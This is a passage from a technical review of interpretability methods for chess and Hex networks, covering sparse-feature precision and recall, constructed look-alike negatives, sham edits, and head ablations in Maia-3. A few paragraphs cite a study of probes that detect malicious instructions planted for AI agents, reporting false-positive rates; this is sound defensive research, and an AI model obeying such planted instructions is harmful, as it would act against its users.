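The best measure depends on how a researcher uses the sparse feature. Lin and colleagues trace Leela's choice of a move through individual firings and describe each step by the name of the feature involved. Precision matters most for that purpose because it estimates how often the description is true. A feature can have a false-positive rate of only 0.05 per cent and still be wrong in a third of its firings.

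Recall matters when a researcher draws a conclusion from a feature not firing. In one position, a feature for the squares covered by an opponent's rook does not fire on h7, and Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rook does not defend the pawn there. They are right, as the board shows. But the feature has a recall of 23.8 per cent, so it fails to fire on 76 per cent of the squares that such a rook does cover, and its absence reduces the odds of coverage by only about a quarter. (The feature's name refers to a rook but its published rule refers to a knight, presumably by mistake, since knights do not move along ranks.) Their other evidence is better. When they copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of capturing on h7 with the queen fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent.

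The false-positive rate is most useful when a researcher measures it on look-alikes. Suppose that all 49 of the mate-threat feature's false alarms are among 500 squares where the queen could give check beside the king but the king could escape. The feature would then fire on about 10 per cent of these near-threats. Its recall is also 10 per cent, so it would fire about as often on real threats and could not distinguish the two. Its precision would be 67 per cent only because the sample contained twice as many real threats as near-threats. A researcher could not detect this problem from the three overall rates.

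### Maia-3: names attached to squares

Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3, a Chessformer network that predicts human moves. They named features from their strongest activations but did not test the names with rules. They chose features less selectively than Lin and colleagues did, annotating the first 20 in each layer. Since the order is arbitrary, these amount to a random sample.

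The names show how uneven such a sample is. One feature marks an enemy rook that is giving check, and another marks squares from which a knight can give check. A third fires for "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Two of the 20 features in the first of the layers are labelled "Not interpretable". The descriptions of others contain the word "usually", which usefully indicates that there are exceptions but not how many.

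Because each activation belongs to a square, a reader can tell which part of a crowded board a feature responds to. Monroe and colleagues found that some features made sense only once they looked at the squares. Knowing the squares also provides a few negatives. If a feature is supposed to mark every square from which a knight can give check, and a board has two such squares but only one activation, the feature has missed one. The reader still doesn't see the boards on which the feature fires weakly or never fires.

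One of the features in the later layer marks an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. Its name leaves unclear whether the piece behind the knight has to be the king, so it needs at least two rules, one for absolute pins and one for pins of any kind. The obvious look-alike is a knight that is attacked by a bishop but has nothing valuable behind it. Another Maia-3 feature, in the earlier layer, marks knights that are attacked by a bishop and defended by one, so the network has activations that respond to attacked knights. Counting the supposed pin feature's firings on the look-alikes would show whether it also responds to unpinned knights.

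### An earlier standard: 95 per cent precision

Karvonen and colleagues had already used a strict precision threshold in 2024, on sparse autoencoders for Chess-GPT and a similar network for the board game Othello. They wrote rules for hundreds of board properties, then used 1,000 games to find the properties each sparse feature detected with a precision of at least 0.95. They predicted that a property was present whenever any of its qualifying features fired, and scored the predictions on another 1,000 games. Of the 21 features that Lin and colleagues tested on Leela, 11 would meet this threshold. The features for mate threats and queen exchanges are among the 10 that would not.

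The threshold applies to each feature separately, and the combined prediction can be less precise. If ten features all fire on the same 95 pins, and each also has five false alarms that the others don't share, each has a precision of 95 per cent. Together they produce 95 hits and 50 false alarms, a precision of 66 per cent. The separate test games matter because they are used to measure the precision of the combined prediction.

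Karvonen and colleagues also looked for the best single feature for each property, trying ten thresholds and keeping the highest F1 score. The table compares these scores with those of linear probes and those of the best features from a copy of Chess-GPT with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe | Best sparse feature | Best sparse feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
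| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For pins, the trained network's best feature scores barely higher than the best one from random weights. The random network's F1 score of 0.25 may not require any information about pins. A feature that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence *q*, so its F1 score is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), which is 0.25 if one position in seven has a pin. A search through thousands of features is likely to find one that scores at least this high, so a study should report the score of an always-firing feature beside that of its best feature.

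An easy cue can also inflate the scores. Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, because the length of the move list alone predicts many of them. Including these pieces would have raised the board-reconstruction score for Chess-GPT's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52. Many features in that layer would then have counted as piece detectors when they only detected that the game had just begun.

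### Starting from the concept

The search can also start from concepts instead of features. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 172 concepts, including ten kinds of absolute pin, and looked for matching sparse features in Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. For each concept, they collected equal numbers of positions with and without it, ranked all 16,384 features by AUROC, and kept the top 100.

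This method uses negatives from the start, so a feature that fires on every crowded board cannot rank highly just because its strongest firings look right. But the results depend on how hard the negatives are, as with any balanced sample. The method also undervalues features that are precise but narrow. AUROC compares positive-negative pairs and counts ties as half. A feature that fires on 10 per cent of positives and 0.05 per cent of negatives fires on neither position in most pairs, so its AUROC is about 0.55, close to the 0.5 of a useless feature. A broad feature that fires on 60 per cent of positives and 30 per cent of negatives scores about 0.65, although nearly all its firings are wrong when positives are rare.

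Jiao and colleagues needed features that influence moves, so this preference may have suited them. When Maia-2 was imitating weak players, amplifying the selected features raised the share of test positions in which it found the best move from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent. Amplifying random features gave 16.3 per cent. The selected features therefore have some connection to the best move, but the experiment does not show that any one of them represents the concept it was selected for.

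### Rewriting the rule or dropping the name

When a rule and a sparse feature disagree, researchers can change the rule or drop the name they gave the feature. The table shows how changing the rule might affect the results for the mate-threat feature. The first row uses the rates for Leela and the assumed prevalence of 1 per cent, and the other rows are invented. In every row the feature fires on the same 149 of 100,000 squares.

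| Rule | Squares that satisfy it | Firings on them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The queen threatens mate | 1,000 | 100 | 67% | 10% |
| The queen threatens mate beside a castled king | 120 | 95 | 64% | 79% |
| The queen can give check beside the king | 4,000 | 140 | 94% | 4% |
| The queen can give check beside a castled king, with a bishop's support | 160 | 135 | 91% | 84% |

A narrower rule improves recall, as the splitting explanation predicts, but does not remove the false alarms. A broader rule removes most of the false alarms but makes recall worse. Only the last rule improves both, by dropping the requirement of mate and adding conditions about the king and the bishop. If that rule held up, "mate threat" would be the wrong name for the feature, even though most of its firings were on mate threats.

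Lin and colleagues found that another queen-exchange feature, in a later layer of Leela, tended to fire more strongly when the queen was protected (a correlation of 0.52). A better rule might therefore include whether the queen is protected. But they measured the correlation only across 1,000 cases where the feature fired, so it does not show whether the feature stays silent when an unprotected queen can be exchanged.

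A researcher who rewrites a rule should test it on new positions, because the old ones were used to choose it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a rule on 100 firings, and each version has a true precision of 67 per cent. Chance moves each measured precision by about 5 points, so if the versions vary independently, the best of the 20 will measure about 76 per cent. On new firings, its precision will be about 67 per cent again. With 1,000 firings, the best version would still measure about 3 points too high. The new positions should come from different games, as in the 2024 study of Chess-GPT, and the researcher should test only the final rule on them, and only once.

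A researcher can keep revising a feature's name indefinitely, since a long enough list of exceptions will fit any set of firings. It helps to decide beforehand what precision and recall a name requires and how many revisions to allow. If no short rule meets the standard, the researcher can still refer to the sparse feature by its number and study how it affects the network's moves.

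## Negative positions built to resemble positive ones

A researcher can also build look-alikes instead of searching for them, by changing one thing in a position so that it no longer has the feature. The researcher then compares the probe's output on the original and edited boards. Because the boards are otherwise nearly identical, a false positive on the edited one is much more informative about the probe than one on a random negative.

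### From a definition to a set of look-alikes

1. Write the feature as a list of conditions that must all hold. For an absolute pin, an enemy bishop, rook or queen must stand on the same rank, file or diagonal as the king. It must be able to move along that line. Exactly one piece must stand between the two, and that piece must belong to the king's side.
2. For each condition, find a small edit that breaks it and leaves the others true as far as possible.
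3. Check that the new position is legal. Each side needs exactly one king, no pawn may stand on the first or last rank, and the side that has just moved may not be in check.
4. Run the labelling program on the edited board. On a full board, an edit that ends one pin can create another.
5. Record what else changed, such as material, the number of legal moves, the engine's evaluation and every other feature for which there is a rule.
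6. Run the network and the probe on both boards and store the two outputs as a pair.

Jenner and colleagues automated much of this for Leela, though for a different purpose. Their program makes one change at a time, either adding a pawn on an empty square, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. A typical position has a few hundred legal variants. They wanted edits that spoil the best move, so they kept only variants in which Leela's probability for that move was below 10 per cent. From these they chose the one that least changed the move probabilities of a much weaker network, so that the reason the best move no longer worked would be subtle.

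For a negative control, the filter should instead keep variants in which the labelling program no longer finds a pin. The last step can stay the same. Using a second network to choose the mildest edit helps because the choice then doesn't depend on the activations under test.

### A pinned knight on a bare board

The simplest example has four pieces:

`4r1k1/8/8/8/8/4N3/8/4K3 w - - 0 1`

This is a FEN string. It lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, separated by slashes, and each rank from the a-file to the h-file. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. So "4r1k1" means four empty squares, a black rook on e8, an empty square, a black king on g8 and another empty square. White has a knight (N) on e3 and a king on e1. The "w" means White is to move. The two dashes mean neither side can castle and no en passant capture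 is possible. The last two numbers are the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move.

The rook on e8 pins the knight to the king. Each edit in the table removes the pin.

| Edit | New board | Condition broken | Change in material | What a firing would suggest the probe detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a white pawn on e2 | `4r1k1/8/8/8/8/4N3/4P3/4K3` | Only one piece stands in between | White gains a pawn | A rook on the king's file, however many pieces are in the way |
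| Replace the rook with a bishop | `4b1k1/8/8/8/8/4N3/8/4K3` | The attacker can move along the line | Black has a bishop instead of a rook | Any enemy piece in line with the king and a white piece |
| Make the knight black | `4r1k1/8/8/8/8/4n3/8/4K3` | The piece in between is White's | White loses a knight and Black gains one | A single piece of either colour between rook and king |
| Move the white king to d1 | `4r1k1/8/8/8/8/4N3/8/3K4` | The king is on the line | None | A rook that attacks a knight |
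| Move the rook to d8 | `3r2k1/8/8/8/8/4N3/8/4K3` | The attacker is on the line | None | A knight in front of its king |

A probe that does not fire on one of these boards has passed only the test in that board's row. For instance, a probe for "a rook faces the king" would fire on the board with the extra pawn but not on the last two boards.

The table doesn't cover every rival reading. With the pin, White has five legal moves, all by the king. Four of the edits free the knight and give White between 11 and 13. The board with the black knight leaves White only three. A probe that merely detected a shortage of moves would therefore pass four of the tests and fail on the black knight, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it ignores the colour of the piece in between. A sixth board can settle this:

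`3r2k1/8/8/8/8/6P1/5P2/4K2N w - - 0 1`

White's own pawns on f2 and g3 block the knight on h1, so it can't move even though nothing pins it. White again has exactly five legal moves.

Positions with very few pieces make the logic easy to check, but they are not typical of the positions used to train a network or a probe. This one also has its move number set to 1, when all 32 pieces should still be on the board. A network that takes the move number as input, as AlphaZero does, would receive a combination that never occurs in a game. Researchers should set such counters to plausible values and, more importantly, repeat the edits on several hundred positions from real games.

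### Scattered templates in Hex

The clearest published precedent in a board game comes from Hex, in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style network that plays on a 9-by-9 board. They tested nine concepts, each defined by a template of cells. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

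Each concept has 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training the probes and 500 for testing them. For the positives, a program placed the template somewhere on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. The negatives have the same piece statistics, but the program moved the template's own pieces to random cells. In a second version of most concepts, a chain also connects the template to the edges of the board, so that using it wins the game.

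Scattering the pieces controls for how full the board is. Because Hex has no captures, this also controls for how far the game has gone, so a probe can't use either cue to tell positives from negatives.

Scattering a template's pieces at random rarely produces a near miss. On a 9-by-9 board, two randomly placed pieces are the right distance apart for a bridge only about 5 per cent of the time. A probe that detected this distance but ignored what lay between the pieces would therefore be right on at least 94 per cent of the scattered boards. A negative that would expose this flaw keeps both pieces in place and puts an enemy piece in one of the two cells between them, so that the opponent can cut the connection by filling the other.

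Chess would have the same problem. If a program randomly placed a king, a knight and an enemy rook on an otherwise empty board, the rook would share a rank or file with the king in 14 of 63 placements, or 22 per cent. In most of those, the knight would not be between them, so the king would be in check. The program would never produce boards with two pieces between the king and the rook, or with a bishop in place of the rook.

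Lovering and colleagues added a second control, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. They applied the same random rearrangement of cells to every board and left the labels unchanged. The rearranged boards carry the same information as the originals, but the rearrangement separates neighbouring cells, so nothing the network has learned about Hex should help. They trained new probes on the activations for these boards and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from that of the real probes.

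Selectivity was high for templates connected to the edges and slightly lower for the others. It was low for the two concepts based on ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge. Both the real probes and the control probes detected ladders easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders have fewer possible configurations because they occur only at the edges. A probe can memorise a short list of cell combinations even after a rearrangement.

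A chess study could not copy this control directly. In Hex, all pieces of one colour are alike and may stand on any cell, but rearranging the squares of a chess position would put pawns on the first rank and leave both kings in check. A low score might then only mean that the network produces disordered activations for impossible boards.

### What else an edit changes

Edits to a chess position also have side effects when the resulting board is legal. The pinned queen that McGrath and colleagues describe is a hard case. Suppose the white queen is on e3, the white king on e1 and the black rook on e8, and the edit must make the queen safe from capture while keeping her pinned. Placing a piece between the rook and the queen prevents the capture but ends the pin. Adding a white rook on a8 pins the black rook to its king on g8, so the black rook can no longer capture on e3 but still pins the queen.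 However, this edit also gives White an extra rook and leaves Black with a pinned piece.

Edits can also change who is winning. The original position has only the two kings, a white knight and a black rook, and is a draw, as rook against knight normally is. Changing the knight to black leaves White with a lone king against a rook and a knight, which is lost. If the probe's output falls after this edit, the probe may be tracking the evaluation rather than the concept it is meant to detect.

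Small edits change the best move even more easily. In a test described in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), researchers shifted a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles, keeping the positions legal, and the language model under study chose a different move in 96 per cent of the variants. They did not try to preserve the solution, and a single square often decides whether a tactic works in a puzzle, so quiet positions should be less sensitive. Still, editing a pin out of a puzzle will usually change the solution too, so a probe that detects only the presence of a tactic would pass the control without detecting pins.

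When every possible edit also changes something besides the feature being tested, two edits with opposite side effects can help. Adding a white pawn on e2 to the bare board puts a second piece between rook and king and gives White more material. Adding a black pawn on e5 instead also puts a second piece between them but gives Black more material. If the probe's output falls by the same amount both times, material is not the cause.

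In game positions, swapping two pieces often works better than replacing one. If Black has a rook on e8 and a bishop on c8, swapping them puts the wrong kind of piece on the king's file without changing the material.

### Sham edits and paired differences

Even a swap changes the board, and that change could by itself lower the probe's output. A sham edit measures this effect by changing the board in a similar way while leaving the feature intact.

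The Nimzo-Indian Defence, a common opening, gives a good position for this. After three moves by each side, Black's bishop on b4 pins the white knight on c3 to the king on e1:

`rnbqk2r/pppp1ppp/4pn2/8/1bPP4/2N5/PP2PPPP/R1BQKBNR w KQkq - 2 4`

| Condition | Edit that breaks it | Sham edit that keeps the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Only one piece stands in between | Move White's bishop from c1 to d2 | Move the same bishop to f4 |
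| The attacker can move along the line | Swap Black's bishop on b4 with the knight on f6 | Swap the same bishop with Black's queen |
| The piece in between is White's | Swap the knight on c3 with Black's knight on b8 | Swap the knight on c3 with White's bishop on f1 |
| The king is on the line | Swap White's king and queen | Move White's king to d2 |
| The attacker is on the line | Move Black's bishop from b4 to d6 | Move the same bishop to a5 |

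None of these ten edits changes the material. The black knight placed on c3 cannot come from f6, because the white knight that replaced it there would check the king on e8, and that position is illegal with White to move. After the king and queen are swapped, the bishop pins the knight to the queen instead of the king, so this board also tests whether the probe distinguishes an absolute pin from a relative one. Both king edits remove White's right to castle, so the researcher has to change the castling letters in the FEN string.

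Let *s* be the probe's sum, *w · z + b*. The effect of the pin is the drop after the breaking edit minus the drop after the sham edit:

[s(original) − s(broken)] − [s(original) − s(sham)] = s(sham) − s(broken)

The fairest comparison is between the sham and the broken board, because the original's score cancels out when the sham's effect is subtracted from the breaking edit's. Suppose *s* is 3.0 on the original, 2.6 with the bishop on f4 (the sham) and −1.4 with the bishop on d2 (the broken board). The breaking edit lowers *s* by 4.4. Moving a bishop at all accounts for 0.4 of that, which leaves 4.0 for the second piece on the line. The original is still worth running because it shows whether sham edits disturb the probe. If *s* had dropped to −1.0 with the bishop on f4, the probe would have missed a real pin, and its negative score with the bishop on d2 would be no evidence that it can distinguish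 a real pin from a broken one.

The average difference over many originals shows whether the probe responds to the pin, but it does not give the false-positive rate, which depends on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes for malicious instructions by pairing each attack with a twin, the same moment of the same task without the attack. Their ordinary probes ranked attacks above twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87, but at the default threshold they also flagged 80 per cent of the twins. A pin probe's score could likewise fall from 6.0 to 2.0 in every pair, and the probe would still fire on every negative if its threshold were below 2.0.

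A sham edit matches the breaking edit only roughly. For example, a bishop on d2 defends the knight on c3, but a bishop on f4 does not. One way to remove cues from individual squares is to use every combination of several placements. On the bare board, putting the white king on d1 or e1, the knight on d3 or e3, and the rook on d8 or e8 gives eight legal positions. The knight is pinned in the two where all three pieces share a file. In two others the rook gives check because the knight is on the wrong file, and in the remaining four the rook does not face the king. Each piece stands on each of its squares in exactly one of the two pins and three of the six negatives, so no single placement helps to predict the label. A probe that fires on both pins and none of the negatives must be using the pieces' positions relative to each other.

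### Boards unlike anything in training

Both look-alikes and shams may be so odd that the network processes them differently from ordinary positions. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move from a FEN string. They left out of the training data every position with more pieces of one kind than a side starts with. Then they tested the network on constructed boards with two kings, up to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights. Its move was legal on 90.2 per cent of these boards, compared with 100 per cent of ordinary test positions. It matched Stockfish's first choice on only 2.0 per cent of the constructed boards, compared with 56.3 per cent of ordinary positions.

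Milder oddities did much less harm. On 1,000 puzzles from real games in which a side had, for example, an extra queen from promotion, 99.6 per cent of the network's moves were legal. All four illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece. The other 338 positions with a pinned piece produced legal moves, although in many of them the network may have chosen to move another piece regardless of the pin.

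Handmade positions can look ordinary and still be hard for the model. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used handcrafted puzzles of a certain type in which two different first moves both lead to mate in two, because none of the four million puzzles on Lichess seemed to qualify. Leela did not always find a mate, even in relatively simple puzzles. The paper suggests that such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training.

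Editing a position can also make a network's input contradict itself. Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, so if a researcher adds a pawn only to the current one, the earlier positions don't account for it. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current board and inventing a valid sequence of earlier positions. The choice usually hardly affected Leela's output, but sometimes it made a large difference for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history, which did not weaken its play, and used that version in all their experiments.

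Unfamiliar boards can make a bad probe look good on negative controls. If strange positions lower the probe's sum in general, it will classify look-alikes as negative whatever it detects. The best safeguard is to measure recall on sham edits. A probe that detects 95 per cent of the original pins and 93 per cent of those with a sham edit still works on edited boards, so its negative results on the look-alikes are informative. If its recall on shams is only 40 per cent, the false-positive rate on look-alikes means very little. For networks that may output illegal moves, a second check is the share of their moves on the edited boards that are legal. This check doesn't work for Leela, which rules out illegal moves automatically.

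### Near misses from real play

A researcher can avoid strange boards by searching games for near misses. Each row of the tables above becomes a search rule, such as "an enemy rook on the king's file with exactly two pieces in between". The resulting positions are natural, with a consistent history and plausible move counters. However, they are not matched to positives, so they are useful mainly for measuring a false-positive rate, while built pairs are better for finding its cause.

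Branching off from a game combines some of the strengths of both. Press and Golubev (2026) did this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* to test explanations of chess moves. They asked language models to write a rule, as a short program, that is true of positions where one side keeps its advantage and false of those where it has chosen a worse move. To make harder negatives, they followed a good line of play, replaced one of the later moves with a weaker one that lost the advantage, and kept the resulting position. These "nearby negatives" tend to resemble the positives because they share most of their moves with them. The models did not see the nearby negatives while writing the rules.

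One rule from GPT-5.5 only required White to have bishops on c1 and g2. It fitted the examples the model was given, but it was also true of every nearby negative. Press and Golubev score a rule by its lowest accuracy on the positives, the ordinary negatives and the nearby negatives, so this rule scored zero. An average of the three would have given it 67 per cent if it had been right about all the positives and ordinary negatives. The same scoring would suit a pin probe. Its score would be the lowest of its recall and its accuracy on each kind of look-alike, so that success on easy negatives could not hide failure on a hard kind.

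A researcher can build a nearby negative for a pin by changing the move that created it. If Black pinned a knight by playing a rook to e8, the negative is the same game with the rook played to d8 instead. This also works for networks such as Chess-GPT, which read a list of moves and have no board to edit. Changing "Re8" to "Rd8" alters one character of that list. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar construction to study a network that plays Othello, with branches that differ in a single token of the move list.

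Sorting negatives by the probe's own output also finds near misses, which tend to be hard. In tests of models that match images with captions, *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) found that success was 14 to 42 percentage points lower on negatives mined with the model under test than on handcrafted ones. Near misses found this way can suggest new search rules, but they can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate.

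### Look-alikes held out of training

Researchers can add these look-alike negatives to the training set, but that produces a new probe, so they should first record how the old probe did on them. The new probe may also have learned only to recognise those particular kinds of exception.

Kale and Vishwanath found that adding one kind of matched negative to a classifier's training data reduced false positives more on that kind than on the other. They used the twins without an attack and look-alikes in which a harmless notice had the attack's formatting. With ordinary training data, the classifier flagged 57 per cent of the twins and 96 per cent of the look-alikes. Adding only twins reduced the rates to 22 per cent for twins and 89 per cent for look-alikes, while adding only look-alikes reduced them to 37 per cent for twins and 12 per cent for look-alikes.

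They also kept one kind of negative, harmless instructions meant for a human reader, out of training. Their standard probes flagged 90 per cent of these, and probes trained with both kinds of matched negative flagged 33 per cent. The improvement carried over to negatives left out of training, but the rate was still about three times the 11 per cent for look-alikes included in training.

With five kinds of look-alike for a pin, a researcher can train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each kind has been left out once. If the false positive rate on the left-out kind is always about as low as on the others, the probe has probably found something close to the pin itself. If the probe fires on most boards with two pieces between the attacker and its target unless it has trained on such boards, it has learned exceptions one by one and will probably also fire on look-alikes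 that nobody has thought of.

The pins need to be as varied as the negatives. If all the edited boards in the training set are negatives, the probe can learn to detect traces of editing, such as a king that has moved while the rest of its side is still on its starting squares. Adding the sham edits as positives removes this shortcut. Recall also needs checking on new kinds of position. Kale and Vishwanath's improved probes flagged only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text in applications they had not been trained on, while the standard probes flagged 95 per cent.

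## Knight forks and pins: edited positions combined with interventions

Edited boards show what a detector responds to, but not whether the network uses that information. To test that, researchers change the network's activations during a run and see how the output changes. Two studies from 2026 added controls to such interventions, one on knight forks in Maia-3 and the other on absolute pins in a transformer that plays without search. In both, the controls changed the interpretation of the results.

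### Reading a fork from the move scores

David Litman studied knight forks in the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, and published the results in three forum posts without peer review. His detector was first a layer-by-layer reading of move scores and later a single attention head, rather than a trained probe.

Maia-3's last step turns the final activations into a score, called a logit, for each of 4,352 possible moves. Litman applied this step to the activations at 18 points in the network, as if the computation had ended there. This technique, the logit lens, needs no labels or training. It shows how strongly the activations at each depth support a particular move, but not whether they represent that move as a fork.

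Litman collected 500 knight forks from Lichess games. In each, the knight moved to attack the king and queen without capturing anything or being open to immediate capture. Litman then recorded where in the model the logit of the forking move first rose above 2.5. For 92 per cent of the forks, this happened just after the attention step of layer 5, the sixth of eight layers. This is plausible because a fork involves several squares, and only attention steps move information between squares.

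Litman admits the threshold of 2.5 is somewhat arbitrary. A first crossing also doesn't mean that the network's final output will be that move. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) applied an extended logit lens to Leela and found correct puzzle solutions that appeared in early layers and disappeared in later ones.

### The same knight move with its targets removed

The 92 per cent could arise because layer 5 is where any strong move becomes readable, or any knight move, or any check. Litman tested these explanations by removing the fork's targets while keeping the knight's starting and landing squares the same, and by tracking a different move on the original board.

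| Move | Share that first became readable at layer 5 | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Knight forks king and queen | 92% | |
| Same move, queen deleted | about 70% | Layer 5 responds to checks |
| Same move, king relocated | 32% | Layer 5 responds to attacks on the queen |
| Same move, neither target | 6% | Layer 5 responds to any knight move |
| Second-best move on the original board | 18% | Layer 5 responds to any strong move |

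The second-best moves became readable at many different depths, which is evidence against layer 5 handling strong moves in general. This control is rather loose, though, because the second-best move may be made by a different piece and is usually much worse than winning a queen.

Deleting the queen is a much closer match, but the knight still gives check, which the opponent has to answer. In Litman's main example, a black knight moves from e4 to f2 and attacks a white queen on d3 and a king on h1. The move is also checkmate, with or without the queen. After the queen was deleted, the check was still the network's first choice in 172 of the 500 positions.

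At layer 5, 70 per cent of the checks became readable, although only 34 per cent were the top choice. Litman took this as further evidence that layer 5 isn't simply where the best move emerges. With 500 positions, the margins of error are about 2 points for the forks' 92 per cent and 4 points for the checks' 70 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap. Attacking the queen as well seems to make a move readable more often.

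Relocating the king removes the check but leaves the knight's attack on the queen. The king's new square had to be legal, and the king could not defend the knight's landing square or be in check after the move. Of the knight moves in these edited positions, 32 per cent became readable at layer 5 and about another 29 per cent at layer 6. The layer 5 figure is therefore not a false-positive rate, because it leaves out the moves that became readable later.

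Comparing the four versions of the knight move also shows whether the fork amounts to more than its parts. Starting from the 6 per cent with neither target, the check adds 64 points and the attack on the queen adds 26. If the two effects simply added up, the fork would reach 96 per cent, close to the observed 92. Shares can't exceed 100 per cent, so Litman made the same calculation with the logits:

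interaction = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

The result was near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concluded that the network mostly builds the fork from a check and an attack on the queen, and that layer 5 probably handles forcing moves, with forks as the clearest case.

The 6 per cent result does not rule out that layer 5 computes the scores of knight moves in general. A knight move that attacks nothing is often a poor move, so its logit may never reach 2.5 at any depth. Layer 5 could process every knight move, raise the scores of only the good ones, and still produce this result. A threshold set relative to the move's final score would help to show whether it does. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, a later paper by Litman, uses such a threshold and records where the logit reaches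 75 per cent of its final value.

### Removing an attention head

The logit lens shows where a move becomes readable, but not which component is responsible. Of the eight attention heads in layer 5, head 5 stood out in the example. In this head, the knight's starting square gave 23.8 per cent of its attention to the landing square, about 15 times its share if attention were spread evenly over the board. Part of a head's attention in Maia-3 comes from learned geometric patterns, and the pattern for head 5 looked like the moves of a knight.

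A suggestive attention pattern isn't enough to label a head by its function. Litman also found a head whose pattern looked just like a bishop's moves but had no relation to where bishop moves became readable. Ablation was a better test. Litman removed one head's output from layer 5 and ran the rest of the network as usual.

Removing head 5 lowered the logit of the forking move by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.14. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 2.94 divides the odds of playing the fork rather than any given alternative by about 19. The fork also stopped being the top move in 62 of 100 positions when head 5 was removed, compared with at most 11 for any other head.

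This is strong evidence that head 5 matters when the network plays a knight fork. However, every move in this test was a knight fork, so a head that supported every good knight move would also have passed. The test therefore doesn't show that head 5 is a fork detector, just as evaluating a probe only on positive positions doesn't show that the probe is specific to its concept.

### From "fork detector" to "grader of knight moves"

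Litman ran further ablations to test two predictions implied by the name "knight-fork detector". If the fork matters, removing the head should also affect forks by other pieces. If the head is specific to forks, removing it should have little effect on knight moves that don't fork anything. In the table, a negative number means the logit fell without head 5, so the head normally supports the move, while a positive number means the head normally suppresses it.

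| Kind of move | Mean change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |
| Knight attack on a pawn, no real threat | −0.11 |
| Knight attack on a bishop, no real threat | −0.01 |
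| Knight attack on a rook, no real threat | +0.13 |
| Knight attack on a queen, no real threat | +0.56 |

The 250 pawn forks are the most informative control. They have the same targets and win the same material as the knight forks, yet removing head 5 had an average effect near zero on them. Large effects in opposite directions could produce the same average, but that is unlikely here because nearly all of these forks are strong moves, and a head that supports forks in general should have supported them. "Fork" is therefore too broad a description of the head's role, since it includes pawn forks.

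It is also too narrow, because the head affects many knight moves that fork nothing and lowers the scores of some of them. Litman now calls the head a "knight move auditor" that supports knight moves with a real threat and suppresses pointless ones. Its effect on bad quiet moves is almost three times as large as on bad moves that make a threat.

The four averages for good and bad moves suggest that the head's effect depends more on the general quality of a knight move than on whether it makes a threat. Going from a bad move to a good one changes the effect by about 1.0, whether or not the move makes a threat. Going from a quiet move to a threatening one changes it by only about 0.4.

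The comparison between good and bad moves is partly circular. A move counted as good if the network gave it the highest probability, and as bad if it ranked far down the list with a probability of at most 2 per cent. Head 5 contributes to those probabilities, so this selection favours good moves whose probability the head happened to raise and bad moves whose probability it happened to lower. Some of the contrast would therefore appear even if the head's output were unrelated to a move's merit. Labels from an independent engine such as Stockfish would avoid this.

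For attacks without a real threat, Litman looked for attacks on pieces that were defended or not worth winning, with 400 examples for each kind of target. But even a defended queen is worth more than a knight, so a safe knight that attacks a queen always makes a threat. Litman's rule for the good and bad moves also counts any attack on a more valuable piece as a real threat. If an attack on a queen is not a real threat, it may be because the opponent can take the knight. The steady change from pawns to queens could then partly reflect how often the knight is lost.

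Removing head 5 on the boards without a queen would be a useful ablation. The tests on good and bad moves excluded all checks, so they don't measure how much of the 2.94 drop comes from the check alone. If the drop were nearly as large without the queen, "knight checks" would explain most of the original result.

Despite these problems, the evidence from pawn forks is enough to reject the name "fork detector", and it doesn't depend on how one defines a good move or a real threat.

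### Other sizes and skill levels

Litman lists several limits. All the positions come from games in which someone played the fork, so hard-to-find forks may be missing. Litman changed the rules for selecting moves after noticing flaws, such as overlooked discovered checks, and every result depends on these rules. The logit lens can't detect information that the final step of the network doesn't use. The experiments also used only the smallest model, set to imitate very strong players.

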